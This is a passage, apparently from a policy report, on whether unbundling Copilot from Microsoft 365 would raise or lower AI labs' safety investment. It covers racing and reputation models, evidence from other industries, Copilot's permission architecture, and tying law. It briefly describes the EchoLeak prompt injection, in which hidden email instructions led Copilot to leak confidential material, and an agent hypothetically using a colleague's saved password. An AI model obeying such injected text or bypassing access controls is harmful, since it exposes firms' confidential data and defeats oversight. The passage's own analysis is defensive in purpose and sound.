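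The argument for such clauses is strongest when the danger comes from people who can choose any model. If a careless lab's assistant will explain how to make a poison, a poisoner can use that one, and a refusal from ChatGPT prevents less harm. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the lab's own system. The break-in at Hugging Face would have done just as much damage if every other lab had been careless. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. Rivals' safeguards count in its test of whether people might misuse a model, but not in the corresponding test for models that could speed up AI research or act against their developers' wishes. For protecting models from theft, however, matching other labs' security is acceptable in both cases.

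### How one lab's customers could affect another's safeguards

None of these clauses mentions market share. They depend on what a rival's model can do and how well the rival controls it, so a shift in customers would affect whether they apply only if it changed one of those things.

If a remedy sent many paying customers to a lab with weak safeguards, the extra revenue could pay for a larger training run, and the lab might release a dangerous model a year earlier. Three other labs could then lower their standards, even if they lost no customers themselves. OpenAI could reduce its safeguards against that danger, subject to its conditions, and Google DeepMind could count its own release as adding little risk. Anthropic might no longer have to delay if it had been ahead.

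Good practices could spread too, but Anthropic's policy makes that harder. Anthropic's duty to match its competitors' strong safeguards or delay a release ends if even one capable competitor lacks them. If one competitor has an unusually good safeguard, Anthropic only has to make a significant effort to match it, and only if that costs no more than it cost the competitor. Anthropic doesn't have to delay a release in the meantime.

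If the customers went to a careful lab instead, the lab might gain a lead that let it spend longer on testing. Anthropic's policy would require the company to take that extra time if its lead were large enough. But the company would need clear evidence that no one was about to catch up, which is hard to get when several labs are releasing models of similar ability. The careless labs might also stay at the frontier without the lost revenue. Meta, for example, can pay for its models out of advertising.

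For the same reason, a remedy against Copilot probably wouldn't trigger these clauses. Few of the people leaving it would choose Grok or DeepSeek, and both labs have kept releasing models without Copilot's customers. A model can also count as a careless rival even if hardly anyone uses it. Google DeepMind's framework is based on what is publicly available, so a model on a download site with a few thousand users could count as much as an assistant with a billion.

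## Whether more competition raises or lowers spending on safety

Competition could make AI labs spend less on safety, because a lab that tests a model for an extra month may lose customers to one that doesn't. It could also make them spend more, because customers can leave a careless lab only if they have an alternative. Either way, a lab's market position would affect its safety practices, as the fourth claim says. But a remedy that increased competition would harm safety in the first case and help it in the second.

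Nobody appears to have measured how competition changes what AI labs spend on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, expects competition to work against safety. It bases this on incentives, arguing that a lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that companies may have too little reason to prevent harms to other people. It also finds limited evidence that the safety measures several labs have adopted voluntarily are effective in the long term.

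*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists reports on AI models by the British, French, Japanese and Portuguese competition authorities and says that none systematically examined how competition and safety affect each other. The available evidence therefore comes from economic models and from other industries.

### Racing to be first

The best-known model in which competition reduces safety is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly given a level of ability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, which is its ability minus its care, builds the AI. If the winner's care is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' care does not affect these chances.

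Suppose no team knows how able any team is, including itself. Each then chooses the level of care

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, and *μ* is the top of the range of ability, which starts at 0. The letter *e* stands for "enmity". It is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

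With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a care level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Four teams each choose 0.25, and the chance is 75%. Teams take less care when there are more of them because a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. Cutting care by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by about 0.01 however many rivals it has. But a team wins half the time against one rival and a quarter of the time against three, so the same cut adds half as much to the chance of disaster with four teams as with two.

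The result changes with what the teams know. The table applies the formulas in the paper to a milder enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Ability from 0 to 1: two teams | Five teams | Ability from 0 to 5: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when ability matters much more than care and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. AI labs are probably closer to the bottom row, because they publish benchmark scores and can see roughly how close their rivals are.

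These results depend on the strong assumptions that only the winner matters, that taking more care always slows a team down, and that the teams have no customers, revenue or reputation. Moving office workers from one existing lab's assistant to another's would therefore change nothing in this model. A remedy would matter only if it changed the number of teams or how much each minded losing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a commercial prize. Labs race from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business.

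| Case | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a head start worth half as much | 29 months | 49% |

Gan took the 75% assumption from another group's worked example, so only the differences between the rows are informative. An extra lab makes the others race harder because it is one more rival whose prize they can take. But the last row shows that the number of labs may matter less than how much each gains by being first. Gan suggests that being first would count for less if customers could easily switch to a later model.

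This is a reason to think unbundling could reduce racing. If a remedy kept a fourth lab in business, the chance of catastrophe in this model would rise by 6 points. If it made switching easy enough to halve the value of a head start, the chance would fall by 26 points. Nobody knows how large either effect would be in practice, and the prize for the first superhuman AI might depend little on who sells assistants to offices.

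Customers also play almost no part in Gan's model. With four labs, each puts 95% of its computing power into research and the other 5% into safety, which leaves nothing for answering customers' questions. Real labs need revenue to pay for their computing power, so the model probably exaggerates how much of it they would put into research.

In Gan's model, labs can spend more on safety and still race. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by raising the share for research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if they did not increase research. With the same safety spending and a common limit on research, it would be about 4%. Gan notes that the White House accord signed in September 2026 by five leading AI companies and the chip maker Nvidia commits them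 to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that, in their model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it can also make the race safer when there are few firms. When there are many, it makes the race more dangerous. In a University of Chicago article about the paper, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026), Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. An unbundling remedy would probably increase the number of competitors instead, since regulators want more firms to be able to compete.

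Rivalry can also make labs wait. Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have a potentially unsafe AI and can either release it now or test it and release it later. If the first to release gains a much larger share of the market, both may release too early, even though they would make more money together by waiting. If being first brings little advantage and the danger is greater, each may hold back to learn from the other's release. Choi and colleagues recommend reducing first-mover advantages, for instance by supporting models whose weights anyone can download. Their model covers only the timing of releases, not how much firms spend on safety.

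Better safety research would not necessarily end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Racing at full speed remains a possible outcome even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a short, simplified race. Its main result, that falling behind drives unsafe development, came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether rivalry itself makes people less careful. If labs behave the same way, a remedy might change the lab that gains customers and also make the lab that loses them less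 careful.

### When one lab supplies competing firms

Many of an AI lab's customers are businesses that compete with each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one lab that supplies all the firms in an industry, using the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the lab and the agencies can pay for extra training to make this less likely.

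The decisions come in four steps:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to give the model, which benefits every firm.
2. Each firm bargains with the lab over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to pay for, which benefits only that firm.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The lab pays nothing when an accident happens, but it still has a reason to prevent accidents because firms will pay higher fees for a safer model.

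Each firm has a target for the total amount of safety training behind the model it uses. It subtracts what the lab has already provided and pays for the rest. The target is

*T* = (*β* × *b* × *A* / *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*)).

Here *b* is the cost of accidents when the model has had almost no safety training, and *λ* is the price of one more training example. *A* is how much profit the firm loses if its costs per sale go up. *β* measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If *β* is 1, doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, and the target is the square root of *b* × *A* / *λ*.

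The number of competing firms, *m*, enters through *A*, which is proportional to

(2 + *γ*(*m* – 2)) / (2 + *γ*(*m* – 1))²,

where *γ* is how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's, from 0 to 1. If *γ* is 0.5, this comes to 2/6.25, or 0.32, with two firms and 3/12.25, or about 0.245, with four. *A* is therefore 23% lower with four firms. Since the target depends on the square root of *A*, it falls by about 12%. A firm that wanted 1,000 training examples when it had one rival wants 875 when it has three. It sells less than before, so reducing the cost of accidents on each sale is worth less to it.

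Competition also pushes safety spending up. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each firm spends more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. In the same example, the target is 15% above that level with two firms and 41% above it with four. Adding firms strengthens this rivalry, but each firm then sells less, and here the lower sales have the larger effect.

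The lab's own incentive to train grows with the number of firms, because the same training serves more of them. The next table continues the example with invented figures for the lab. In it, the lab charges each firm a flat fee, and the benefit of its training grows with the square root of the amount of training. Each firm's target with one rival is 100.

| Competing firms | Each firm's target | Lab provides | Each firm adds | Total behind each firm's model |
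|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 4 | 87 | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| 8 | 72 | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| 16 | 56 | 91 | 0 | 91 |

When the number of firms rises from two to four, the lab doubles its contribution, but the models become less safe because the firms cut their own training by more than the lab adds. With eight firms, the lab provides more training than any of them would have paid for, and beyond that point the total rises again. The lab's safety budget grows throughout, so a regulator who looked only at that budget would miss the decline.

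The same reasoning could apply to unbundling. If separating Copilot from Microsoft 365 led several software firms to build competing office assistants on one lab's models, the lab would have more reason to make those models safe, and each software firm might have less reason to add its own safeguards. But the lab in Tsoy's model sells only to other firms, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic also sell assistants that compete with their customers' products.

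The model has one lab and identical firms. Tsoy argues in an appendix that having several labs would lower their fees without changing how much anyone spends on safety. This holds only if switching labs is difficult for firms. Otherwise the labs would undercut each other until they made no profit and left the market. The option of using a free downloadable model would also lower the lab's fees without changing safety spending, as long as the firms stayed with the lab. Firms that switched to the free model would generally get one with less safety training, because nobody would be selling it and improving its safety for all of them. The economic model's biggest limit is that it covers everyday errors, such as bad advice and offensive answers, but not catastrophic risks.

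### Entrants with less to lose

A well-known company may have to be more careful than a newcomer. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) model how this affects new entrants. An established company in their model damages its reputation if its AI falls below a certain safety standard, while a new company faces a weaker standard. They argue that regulations often apply only to the largest developers, and that a small company's mistakes attract less attention because fewer people use its product.

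Each company trains its model on a mixture of examples that show the most useful answer and examples that show the safest one. The two sometimes conflict, as when a user asks for dangerous information, so training for safety makes the model a little less useful. The established company can't eliminate this loss of usefulness even with unlimited data, so a newcomer with no safety standard can match its performance with a limited amount.

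The established company's size protects it less and less as it grows. At first, the newcomer needs about as much data as its rival. Once the established company passes a certain size, the newcomer's requirement grows more slowly than its rival's data. With figures typical of language models, it grows only eightfold when the established company's data grows 16-fold. Eventually, the newcomer's requirement stops growing.

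This matters for remedies because regulators might open a host product to entrants whose main advantage is taking less care. Holding everyone to similar standards would reduce that advantage but make entry harder. In one part of the model's range, halving the gap between the two companies' standards means the newcomer needs nearly eight times as much data. California's safety law exempts smaller developers from its main duties, which makes entry easier but lets them do less on safety.

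Jagadeesan and colleagues' result depends on safety making a model less useful. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training costs money but leaves the model just as useful, in which case an established company could overcome the handicap by spending more. Each assumption can be right for different practices. An assistant that refuses more requests is less useful to some customers, but a month of testing before release doesn't make its answers worse. Jagadeesan and colleagues also assume that the better-performing model wins the market, but an IT manager who chooses an assistant because it has passed a security review might prefer the established company.

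### Profit, reputation and what buyers can see

People who think competition harms safety often argue that profits pay for safety. Klein and Leffler (1981) made this argument more precise in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. A firm that charges more than its costs could lose that profit if customers discover it has cut corners, so it may keep its promises even if no court would enforce them.

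Suppose a lab spends £15 a month to serve each customer carefully or £12 to do so carelessly, and the interest rate is 1% a month. A careful lab keeps the customer indefinitely, while a careless one keeps the customer until its carelessness is discovered. The table shows the present value of a customer.

| Monthly price | Careful lab | Careless, discovered after one year | Careless, discovered after five years |
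|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £500 | £90 | £360 |
| £15.50 | £50 | £39 | £157 |

At a price of £20, the lab earns more by being careful, even if it could hide carelessness for five years. At £15.50, it earns more by being careful only if customers would find out about carelessness fairly soon. If they would never find out, it earns more by being careless at either price.

A bundle can lower the price a rival lab can charge even when customers keep using the rival's product, as in the example of Windows and the media player. Ending a bundle might therefore give a rival lab more reason to protect its reputation. But it could also start a price war among several assistants, leaving every lab with less to lose from a damaged reputation.

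A lab that earns more from office customers could spend all of the extra profit on training a more capable model sooner, and none of it on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that extra resources made the outcome more dangerous in a race among many firms.

The opposing argument is that a firm with large profits and captive customers has less reason to prevent mistakes, because few customers would leave over them. If Copilot sent the wrong drawings to an engineering firm's client, the engineering firm might still renew its subscription because it needs Word and Excel. If it bought its assistant separately, it could replace it at the next renewal. Suppose a serious mistake would lose a provider 5% of its customers when the assistant is bundled and 30% when it is sold separately. At the same profit per customer, the provider of the separate assistant would have six times as much reason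 to prevent the mistake. The bundled provider would have the stronger incentive only if it earned more than six times as much profit per customer.

Competition can also serve customers who want more safety than most. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, pointed out that a monopolist chooses quality to suit customers who are close to not buying, whose wishes may differ from those of the average customer. Suppose a bank would pay £8 a month extra for complete logs of what its assistant does, while an engineering firm would pay nothing extra and is already thinking of leaving. Keeping the logs costs £2 a month per customer. A provider that charges both the same price can't raise it without losing the engineering firm, so it may leave out the logs, even though they are worth £8 a month to the bank and would cost £4 a month for both customers. A rival could offer them to the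 bank alone.

But the bank can pay for logs only because it can check that they exist. Customers can't easily check how long a lab tested a model, so a lab doesn't win business by testing for longer. When customers can't easily check a safety practice, more competition puts pressure on prices without rewarding labs for taking more care.

### Evidence from other industries

The clearest support for the idea that competition improves safety comes from software companies. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared how quickly companies fixed security flaws that they shared with varying numbers of other companies. Companies released a fix sooner when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when more companies in other markets had it.

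In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that publishing a flaw made a software company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Once a flaw is public, customers can see which companies have fixed it. AI labs are in a similar position when an agent deletes files or leaks data and the incident reaches the news. Competition probably encourages labs to correct such failures quickly, but that helps little if the first failure is a catastrophe.

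Vehicle emissions testing suggests that competition can reduce care when customers want less of it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Drivers wanted to pass, while other people breathed most of the pollution. The study compares garages in different places, so competition may not explain the whole difference, but the loss of customers whose cars failed fits the researchers' explanation.

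An assistant that refuses dangerous requests is in much the same position as a strict garage. The user who is refused may try another assistant, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. The researchers thought the pressure to be lenient would be strongest where firms can't compete freely on price. That describes free assistants, whose makers can't attract users by lowering the price but can refuse less often. Office assistants may be different, because employers rarely want their staff to get help with something illegal.

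Airlines are the usual example of profits paying for safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines later had more accidents and other safety incidents. The link was strongest among smaller airlines. If AI labs are similar, a remedy that took revenue from a small lab would be more worrying than one that took the same amount from Google or Microsoft.

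Yet more competition did not make flying more dangerous overall. The United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes in 1978, and Rose's later review, *Fear of Flying?* (1992), found that accident rates kept falling. Regulators still set minimum standards for maintenance and pilots, and aircraft were improving. Passengers can't inspect an engine, but they hear about crashes, and an airline that has one loses an expensive aircraft. All these protections are weaker for AI labs. A lab may also never learn that its model helped someone cause harm.

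Banks resemble AI labs most closely in that their customers have little reason to check how safe they are. Government insurance repays ordinary depositors if a bank fails, so they gain little by finding out how risky its loans are. Much of the cost of a failure falls on the insurer and the wider economy. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, found that large American banks with more market power held more capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. These banks also paid lower interest on large deposits that the government did not insure, which suggests that depositors with money at risk thought them safer. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced the value of owning a bank, so owners had less to lose by taking risks.

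Later economists disagreed about whether this holds in general. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and De Nicoló pointed out that banks with little competition charge higher interest, which can push their borrowers into riskier projects. In *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010), Martinez-Miera and Repullo combined the two effects and found that adding banks to a concentrated market can first make failures less likely and then, as margins shrink, more likely. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017), Jiang, Levine and Lin studied the removal of American barriers to interstate banking, which exposed some banks to more new competition than others. They found that more competition made banks riskier, lowered their profits and loosened their lending standards.

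The argument about borrowers has no obvious counterpart in AI, so the case for Keeley's view is probably stronger for labs than for banks. His view applies most clearly to testing for catastrophic misuse, which office customers neither see nor pay for. Bank regulators require every bank to hold a minimum amount of capital. Labs face no comparable minimum for this kind of testing, so a price war among assistants would put more pressure on it than on the logs and access controls that customers inspect before they buy.

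## Safeguards built into the bundle, and safety as a legal defence

Office customers can check an assistant's logs and access controls before they buy. Most of Copilot's controls come from Microsoft 365, not from the lab that trained the model, so they may change when a firm replaces Copilot.

### What happens when Copilot reads a file

An engineer at the firm of 300 has the full Copilot licence and asks, in Word, what the firm promised a client about a footbridge. From Microsoft's technical documentation, the steps are roughly these:

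1. Microsoft checks who is asking. The engineer has signed in through Entra, and Copilot follows the same sign-in rules as the rest of the suite. The firm can demand a second proof of identity, or allow access only from computers it manages.
2. Copilot searches emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a customer's data. It finds only what the engineer could open herself.
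3. Copilot checks for labels and encryption. If the engineer may read a document but not copy from it, Copilot gives her a link instead of a summary.
4. Copilot adds the relevant passages to her question and sends both to the model, which writes the answer.
5. Microsoft stores the question and answer in her chat history and records the search in an audit log.

Microsoft promises to keep this data inside its "service boundary", the systems that its Microsoft 365 commitments cover. Each customer also has a separate copy of the software that coordinates the steps, according to Microsoft's training material. Administrators decide which agents staff may use and how long to keep the records, as Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* explains.

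These controls depend on how well the firm manages its own file permissions. If someone once shared the salaries folder with the whole company, Copilot can quote from it to any employee who asks. Previously, an employee would have had to know where to look.

These safeguards also have gaps, which Microsoft lists for administrators. Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, so it can repeat a confidential chat without marking it as confidential. The audit log records that a search took place but not what the user typed or what Copilot replied, and administrators need another tool to read those. The Channel Agent, which answers questions in a shared Teams channel, checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone who will read the answer.

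### What a rival gets and what it must rebuild

Anthropic offers a connector that lets Claude search a customer's Microsoft 365 account. Its permissions are "delegated", which means that Claude acts on behalf of the signed-in user, although the list of them looks alarming, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* (2026) notes. If an engineer can open 400 of her firm's 10,000 drawings, Claude can read those 400 for her, even though the permission mentions all files.

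The owner of the firm's Claude account must switch on the connector, and a senior Entra administrator must then consent for the whole organisation, according to Anthropic's security guide. The administrator can later block access to email, for example, while leaving documents available. Each of Claude's data requests also appears in the customer's Microsoft audit log, according to AdminDroid, a company that makes administration tools.

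So a rival can inherit the identity check, the user's permissions, a log of what it read and an off switch, but it has to supply its own record of the conversation, because the engineer's exchange with Claude takes place on Anthropic's systems. The administrator must then learn a second set of rules for storing and searching chats. Any text Claude has read has also left Microsoft's boundary, and the firm relies on its contract with Anthropic after that.

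Some of the risk comes from how administrators set up the connector. Anthropic has added tools that let Claude send email, change files and post in Teams, and an administrator must consent to them. According to Anthropic's documentation, in one version of the set-up a single click approves the whole list of permissions for every user, and an administrator who wants Claude only to read must then withdraw the writing permissions. A busy IT manager could easily miss that step.

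Anthropic's assurance that users cannot reach other people's private files does not hold for staff with administrative roles, as ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, a researcher's blog post, points out. Claude can do whatever both the connector and the signed-in person are allowed to do, and an administrator may be allowed to do nearly everything. A firm can reduce the danger by keeping its administrator accounts off the connector.

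Microsoft also offers rivals a route that keeps more of its protections. An outside agent can query Work IQ, the feature that Copilot uses. Work IQ searches on the user's behalf, applies permissions and labels, and returns an answer to the agent. Microsoft says this lets outside applications analyze work data without exporting it. The documents are not exported, but the rival still receives the answer, and a good summary of a confidential contract may be as sensitive as the contract.

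| Safeguard | Rival using the ordinary connector | Rival calling Work IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in through Entra | Inherited | Inherited |
| Limits on what each user can open | Inherited | Inherited |
| Labels on protected documents | Weaker than Copilot's, according to the anonymous provider | Inherited |
| Log of what the assistant looked up | Inherited | Inherited |
| Record of the conversation | Rival must build | Rival must build |
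| Data kept inside Microsoft's boundary | No | Documents stay, answers leave |

Microsoft says outside agents can use Work IQ without the Copilot licence that the anonymous provider of AI services complained about. But according to itelio's *General availability of the Work IQ API with Copilot Credits billing*, Microsoft has charged by use since 16 June when outside agents call Work IQ, while its own agents are exempt. Customers that already pay for Copilot also pay this charge when a rival's agent calls Work IQ.

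At a hypothetical price of 1p per request, a firm whose 300 employees each make ten requests a day would pay £600 over a month of 20 working days. The IT manager might reasonably choose the ordinary connector instead, which handles protected documents less well. The charge may reflect what Work IQ costs to run, but Microsoft still sets the price of the safer route and would rather sell Copilot.

### The host as gatekeeper

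A host's owner also decides which models its assistant runs on and what rules they must follow there. Microsoft, which buys for more than 30 million paid seats, can ask a lab to prove that its model resists a new kind of attack, and can send users' questions to another lab's model if the answer is poor. The engineering firm could not do this alone with 300 seats.

In September 2026, Microsoft published the Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a draft set of rules for its own models, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For instance, an agent that could not open a protected drawing would have to report the problem instead of using a colleague's saved password.

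Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also covers only the models that Microsoft trains, while Copilot can send questions to models that OpenAI and Anthropic trained under different rules. Microsoft's permission checks apply whichever model answers, and they don't rely on the model to follow them, so for now they probably protect the firm more than the code does.

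If a remedy spread office customers among several assistants, Microsoft would lose some of its power to make demands of labs. Whether safety would suffer depends on what Microsoft demands. It has cited quality, speed and cost as its reasons for sending work to one model over another. It also competes with the labs it buys from, so it could use a strict test to favour its own models.

### One flaw, many customers

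When nearly every office uses the same assistant, a single flaw can expose all of them. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot might retrieve that email, follow the instructions and pass confidential material to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

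Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. Customers did not have to install anything, which is an advantage of a central service. Another fault did affect customers. BleepingComputer reported that early in 2026 Copilot Chat was summarising emails in people's Sent and Drafts folders despite their confidentiality labels. The labels were one of the bundle's own safeguards, so firms that had set them up carefully were no better protected from this fault than firms that hadn't.

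Spreading customers among more assistants changes the size of the worst accident more than the average damage. If ten assistants each serve a tenth of all firms and each has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in any year, an average of 5% of firms are exposed each year. The average is the same for a single assistant with a 5% chance of a flaw, but that assistant exposes every firm at once about one year in twenty. If the ten assistants' flaws are independent, they almost never expose every firm at once, though at least one assistant has a flaw in about 40% of years.

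This case for variety is weaker if several assistants run on the same lab's model, because they would all share its weaknesses. It is also weaker if small providers make more mistakes. If their chance of a serious flaw were 8%, average exposure would rise by more than half.

A firm that connects several assistants to the same files faces more risk than either calculation suggests, because each assistant gives attackers another way in. If each of three assistants has a 5% chance of a flaw in a given year, the chance of at least one flaw is about 14%. A remedy that led firms to add Claude and ChatGPT while keeping Copilot would increase their exposure, especially if the new assistants could send email.

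### When safety can justify a tie

Microsoft could argue that Copilot belongs with the suite because the combination is safer. American and European courts have heard versions of this argument from other companies for decades and mostly rejected it. They consider it only after a claimant has shown a tie that would otherwise be unlawful.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
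| Are there two products? | Yes, if enough customers want to buy them separately | Much the same |
| How strong must the seller be? | Market power over the main product | Dominance over the main product |
| What counts as tying? | Forcing buyers of the main product to take the other | Giving customers no choice to get the main product without the other |
| What harm must there be? | A substantial amount of trade affected | Foreclosure of competition |
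| Can benefits excuse it? | Narrowly, but courts weigh them fully for software platforms | Yes, if the seller can justify the tie objectively |

The American test comes mainly from *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde*, a 1984 Supreme Court case. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the appeals court decided that judges should weigh benefits against harms when a company ties products to platform software, meaning software that others build programs on. It is unclear whether an office suite qualifies. The European test is the one the Court of First Instance applied to Windows Media Player in 2007. The court rejected the argument that customers paid nothing extra for the player and did not have to use it. Microsoft might make a similar argument about Copilot Chat.

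Foreclosure would probably be the hardest element to prove in Europe. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all been growing, so an authority would have to show that the bundle held them back among office customers in particular.

#### Nails, cartons and cable television

Hilti, a company based in Liechtenstein, made nail guns and the cartridges that fire the nails. It refused to supply cartridges to customers who meant to use other firms' nails, and told the European Commission that those nails were unsafe in its guns. The Commission fined Hilti in 1987, the Court of First Instance upheld the decision in 1991, and the Court of Justice dismissed Hilti's appeal in 1994. The Court of First Instance noted that British law already punished the sale of dangerous products and that Hilti had never asked the British authorities to act. It said it was not a dominant company's job to remove products that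 it "rightly or wrongly" regarded as dangerous.

Tetra Pak made the machines that fill cartons with milk and juice, and required its customers to use only Tetra Pak cartons. It cited public health, among other reasons. In *Tetra Pak II*, which reached the Court of Justice in 1996, the European courts again rejected the defence. Tetra Pak could have protected hygiene by telling customers what specifications a carton had to meet.

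IBM had lost a similar argument in the United States sixty years earlier. It leased its calculating machines only to customers who used its punch cards, saying that bad cards would cause errors. In 1936 the Supreme Court answered that IBM was free to publish its specifications and warn customers against cards that did not meet them.

For an AI assistant, publishing the specification would mean setting out how a program must sign in, respect labels and record what it does. The other half of the Hilti reasoning, that Hilti could have gone to an authority with the power to ban dangerous nails, fits less well. Britain's data protection regulator can act against a company that mishandles personal data, but no British authority licenses assistants before they reach the market, and the AI Security Institute tests models but cannot block them. A host's owner could fairly argue that it had no comparable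 authority to turn to, but it would still have to explain why a published standard would not be enough.

In 1960 an American court partly accepted a quality defence from Jerrold Electronics. In the early 1950s Jerrold sold equipment that brought television to towns with poor reception, and it supplied only complete systems with its own engineers' services. The equipment was delicate and hardly anybody knew how to install it, so early failures could have ruined both the company and the new industry. The court ruled that the policy had been reasonable at the start but that Jerrold had kept it too long. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1961.

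The same reasoning could excuse a bundled assistant during its first years, when few outsiders know how to connect one safely to a firm's files. It is getting harder to apply to reading files, because Claude's connector already reads them using the customer's existing permissions. It may still partly apply to agents that act unsupervised overnight.

#### Arguing against competition itself

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned a professional society's rule, not a tie. The society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider that argument because Congress had chosen competition, and a group of sellers could not defend a restriction by claiming that competition was bad for its industry.

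This limits what a host's owner or a lab could argue in an American court. Microsoft could argue that building Copilot into the suite makes permission checks more reliable, because that is a claim about product quality. It could not defend the tie by arguing that competition between assistants makes labs shorten their safety tests. Economists take this argument seriously, and several of the racing models support it, but a company would have to make it to Congress, not a court.

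The first kind of argument succeeded in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), where a US appeals court accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for Apple to keep other app stores off the iPhone, partly because a closed system gave buyers an alternative to the more open Android. The court also found that Epic, a games company, had not shown that Apple could get the same protection in a less restrictive way at a similar cost. Microsoft would find this argument harder to make, because it already lets Claude and other assistants into customers' accounts and so cannot easily claim that openness is unworkable.

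European authorities require more than a plausible technical concern to justify excluding a service. The Commission ordered Meta to let chatbots back into WhatsApp despite Meta's claim that they strained the app's systems.

### Security exceptions in the newer laws

The EU's Digital Markets Act allows a gatekeeper that must open its operating system to rivals to take measures to protect the system's integrity, but they must be "strictly necessary and proportionate" and the gatekeeper must justify them. On Android, Google could probably require a rival assistant to ask for the user's permission before it reads the screen, as long as Gemini has to ask too, but a ban on every rival would fail the test.

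The exception protects the device, so it would not let Google shut out an assistant on the grounds that the lab behind it had skipped tests for dangerous abilities. A chatbot that helps someone plan an attack does no damage to the phone. A separate article lets the Commission exempt a service from a duty for reasons of public health or public security, but the gatekeeper cannot make that decision itself.

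The EU law covers Windows but not Microsoft's office suite, as Kirkwood, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response to the CMA's Invitation to Comment*.

In Britain the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 includes a countervailing-benefits exemption. It comes into play when the CMA is already investigating a company for breaking a conduct requirement. The CMA must close the investigation if the company shows that:

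- its conduct benefits users or potential users of the service;
- those benefits outweigh the harm to competition;
- the benefits could not exist without the conduct;
- the conduct is proportionate to them; and
- the conduct does not eliminate or prevent effective competition.

If Microsoft broke an interoperability rule by refusing to let outside agents open encrypted drawings, it could probably show a benefit, because fewer agents would mean fewer leaks. But it would struggle to show that the benefit depended on the refusal, because the CMA could ask why an agent that passed the same tests as Copilot should not open the drawings too.

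The exemption counts benefits to users, but a month of testing for catastrophic misuse mainly protects people who don't use the product. A company that restricted rivals to preserve such testing would therefore have trouble meeting the exemption's wording. Microsoft might reply that nearly everyone is a potential user of office software.

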